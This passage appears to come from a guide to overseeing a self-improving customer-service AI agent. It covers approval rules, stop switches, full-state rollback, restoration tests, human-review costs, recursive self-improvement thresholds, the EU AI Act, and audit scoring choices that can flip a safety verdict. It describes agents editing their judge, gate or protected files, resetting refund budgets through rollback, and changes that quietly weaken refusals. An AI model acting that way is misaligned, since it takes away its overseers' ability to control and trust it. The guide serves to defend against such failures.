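|---|---|
| Wording, or the order of routine steps | The gate decides alone, and a person reads a random tenth of accepted changes each month |
| Refunds, personal data or refusals | The customer-service manager approves |
| A new tool, software package or permission | An engineer runs it in the sandbox and approves |
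| Weights | An engineer approves the training run, and the manager approves the tested result |
| Judge, verifiers, gate, log or saved copies | The loop cannot change these; two people outside it must agree |

The text of a change may not show which row it belongs in. For example, a lesson about being more helpful might double the refunds without mentioning money. A fixed program should therefore also compare the test results before and after the change, and send the change to the manager if it alters the result of any refund, privacy or refusal case.

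The approver needs to see specifically what a change would do. The blog post *The Coding Agent Autonomy Curve* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends a dry run for risky actions, which lists what would change without carrying out the action. For a lesson, the equivalent is a list of test conversations in which the old and new versions of the agent behave differently.

### What triggers a review, and who can stop the loop

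The loop should stop automatically after events such as a pass on a canary case, a reply containing another customer's details, a safety score below its floor, an attempt to edit a protected file, or a gap in the log. Other events can wait a day for review, such as growing disagreement between the judge and staff, a sharp rise in the number of accepted changes, or a new version of the underlying model.

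The shop also needs regular reviews, even when no alarm has gone off. Lin and colleagues point out that a loss of 1% per round looks harmless but leaves only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5% of the original level after 50 rounds. Someone should compare the agent with its original version every month, or after every 50 accepted changes if that comes sooner.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) studies AI agents that change code and infrastructure inside an AI company. It defines loss of control as being unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt such changes in time to prevent serious harm. By that standard, a good stop procedure can still be too slow. If a loop releases a version every five hours, as Cursor's can, and the only person allowed to stop it is away for three days after a faulty release, another 14 versions will build on that release.

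For this reason, anyone on duty should be able to stop the loop without asking permission. Only its named owner should be able to restart it, after writing down the cause. The stop switch needs two settings. The first freezes learning but lets the current agent keep serving customers, and the second also takes that agent out of service. Staff can use the first setting freely because it does little harm.

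The owner should not be the only person who controls the judge and the gate, particularly if the owner's bonus depends on the score. A small shop might have the manager own the loop and an outside engineer look after the tests.

### Restoring a whole earlier state

Removing individual bad skills may recover only a small part of the lost performance, so the shop needs to be able to restore the whole system at once. A saved copy has to include the weights, memory, skills, tools, workflow and prompts, along with the versions of the judge and gate, because restoring only some of them would create a combination that nobody has tested. If the shop rents its model, it should also check how long the provider will keep the old version available.

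A full restoration could go like this:

1. Freeze learning and switch customers to human staff or a simple fallback.
2. Use the lineage to find when the fault entered. The version just before the first complaint may already contain it.
3. Restore every part from the same saved copy, and rebuild search indexes and caches from the restored memory.
4. Repeat any deletions that customers have requested since the copy was made. Otherwise the old copy brings Mrs Okafor's address back.
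5. Set aside what the faulty version learned and the conversations it had, so that the loop does not relearn the same lesson.
6. Run the regression suite and compare the results with those in the log for that version.
7. List what the restoration cannot undo, such as refunds and emails, and contact the customers concerned.

Permissions need to be handled separately from the rest of a rollback. Suppose the agent may pay out $500 a week in refunds and has spent $400 when the shop restores Monday's version. If the spending counter goes back to Monday too, the agent can pay out another $500. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol that prevents this. A restored agent counts as a new version with a new place in the lineage, and it inherits only the $100 that remains. Copies of an agent share one budget, and withdrawing permission from an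 ancestor also withdraws it from every version that depends on it. Zhu and Wang prove these properties assuming that every action passes through the control system and that the lineage is complete.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) instead records every change to the agent's rules as an event in the log. An operator can replay a run from before a change and see where the behaviour starts to differ. This would make it much easier to find the right version to restore, but the paper does not test the idea on a self-improving agent.

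### Testing that restoration works

According to a post on tianpan.co, a revert button that nobody has used for six months does not count as a rollback. In the post's example, an agent writes to code, a cache, a search index and an audit record, but the undo function reverses only one of the four.

The shop can test for this with a harmless marker. In a copy of the system, an engineer adds a lesson that replies about kettles should end with an invented phrase. The loop then runs for several rounds so the phrase can spread to other skills. After restoring the earlier state, the engineer searches every store for the phrase, asks the agent about kettles, and reruns the regression suite. The test should also include an invented customer who asked for her details to be deleted after the earlier state was saved, to check that they stay deleted when it is restored.

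Small differences in the scores are normal, even for an unchanged agent. The engineer should also record how long the restoration took. If it took six hours, the shop knows that a faulty agent could keep serving customers for that long, or that staff would have to do its work in the meantime.

### What human review costs

Requiring a person to approve everything can remove the advantage of a loop that runs day and night. How much of the advantage is lost depends on how many changes the loop keeps. AIDE² kept only seven rewrites in eight days, so a person could have read every one, but Shang and colleagues' unfiltered loop added about 35 skills per round.

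Suppose the shop's loop accepts ten changes a day, and each takes 15 minutes to review. Reviewing all of them would take 75 hours a month. If two of the ten affect refunds, privacy or refusals, reviewing only those would take 15 hours. Reviewing a random tenth of the month's other 240 changes would add six hours, for a total of 21.

A sample can miss harmful changes. If 12 of the 240 routine changes are harmful, a sample of 24 has about a 73% chance of including at least one, and even then it finds only some of them. Sampling can reveal that the gate has a problem, but it can't replace approval for changes where a single mistake would be serious.

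Waiting for approval also slows the loop. The shop could let the loop continue in a sandbox while a change awaits approval, but if people rejected the change, the shop would have to discard everything the loop had built on it. Continuing in a sandbox makes sense when people reject few changes.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the shop should measure their error rate as it would a judge's. An engineer can add known bad changes to the review queue and count how many the reviewer approves. Some harmful changes will look fine to any reviewer, as most of the memories in Zhao and colleagues' study would have, so approved changes must also pass the behavioural tests.

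### Proposed thresholds

Operators do not yet have an agreed standard for deciding when a self-improving system needs stricter oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, began work on one in August with the Future of Life Institute and a grant of $875,000, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)* (2026). The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is meant to produce risk thresholds, ways to monitor systems that modify themselves, and procedures for escalating a warning. IST says that people broadly agree on the need for a new kind of oversight but not on its form.

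Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses how to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer one way to distinguish the two. They count repeated improvement as recursive only if the system also becomes better at producing later improvements, and they find that existing systems have done this only in limited settings.

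The shop can apply that distinction now. A better refund lesson improves the agent, but a change to the proposer affects every later lesson, so it should need a person's approval even when it looks minor.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This covers much of what can go wrong in a self-evolving agent, though the article doesn't set a numerical limit or prescribe a test.

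Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that is substantially modified must undergo a new conformity assessment, the check it had to pass before going on the market. For systems that keep learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. A loop that adjusts a few settings within stated limits could fit this exemption fairly easily, but the changes made by a loop that writes its own tools would be much harder to describe in advance.

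The shop's agent would probably not be high-risk if it only answered complaints, but it could become high-risk if it began assessing customers' creditworthiness for payment by instalments. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these rules from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Operators should check the consolidated text for the dates now in force.

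### When the audit itself misleads

An audit can follow every step above and still reach the wrong conclusion because of a software choice that isn't visible in the final figures. Earlier examples include the unfinished answers that Chen and colleagues could count in two ways and the missing ratings that Wahi's scoring program replaced with 3s.

The same thing could determine whether the shop's agent passes its safety test. Suppose the original version refused 288 of 300 harmful requests, or 96%, and the test allows that rate to drop by at most 2 percentage points. The new version refuses 270, complies with 18 and times out on 12.

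| How the program counts timeouts | Refusal rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As refusals | 94.0% | Pass |
| Leaves them out | 93.8% | Fail |
| As failures to refuse | 90.0% | Fail |

A report that gives only "94%, pass" leaves out the scoring rules behind the result, such as how the auditor counted timeouts. The auditor should set these rules before seeing any results and publish them with the raw counts. If another reasonable rule would reverse the verdict, the auditor should report "inconclusive", and the shop should find out why the agent timed out before releasing it.

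Someone other than the auditor should also rescore a sample of the raw answers with a separately written program. The audit itself should be tested on planted faults, such as a version of the agent with its refund limit removed. If that version passes, the shop has no reason to trust the audit's result for the real agent.
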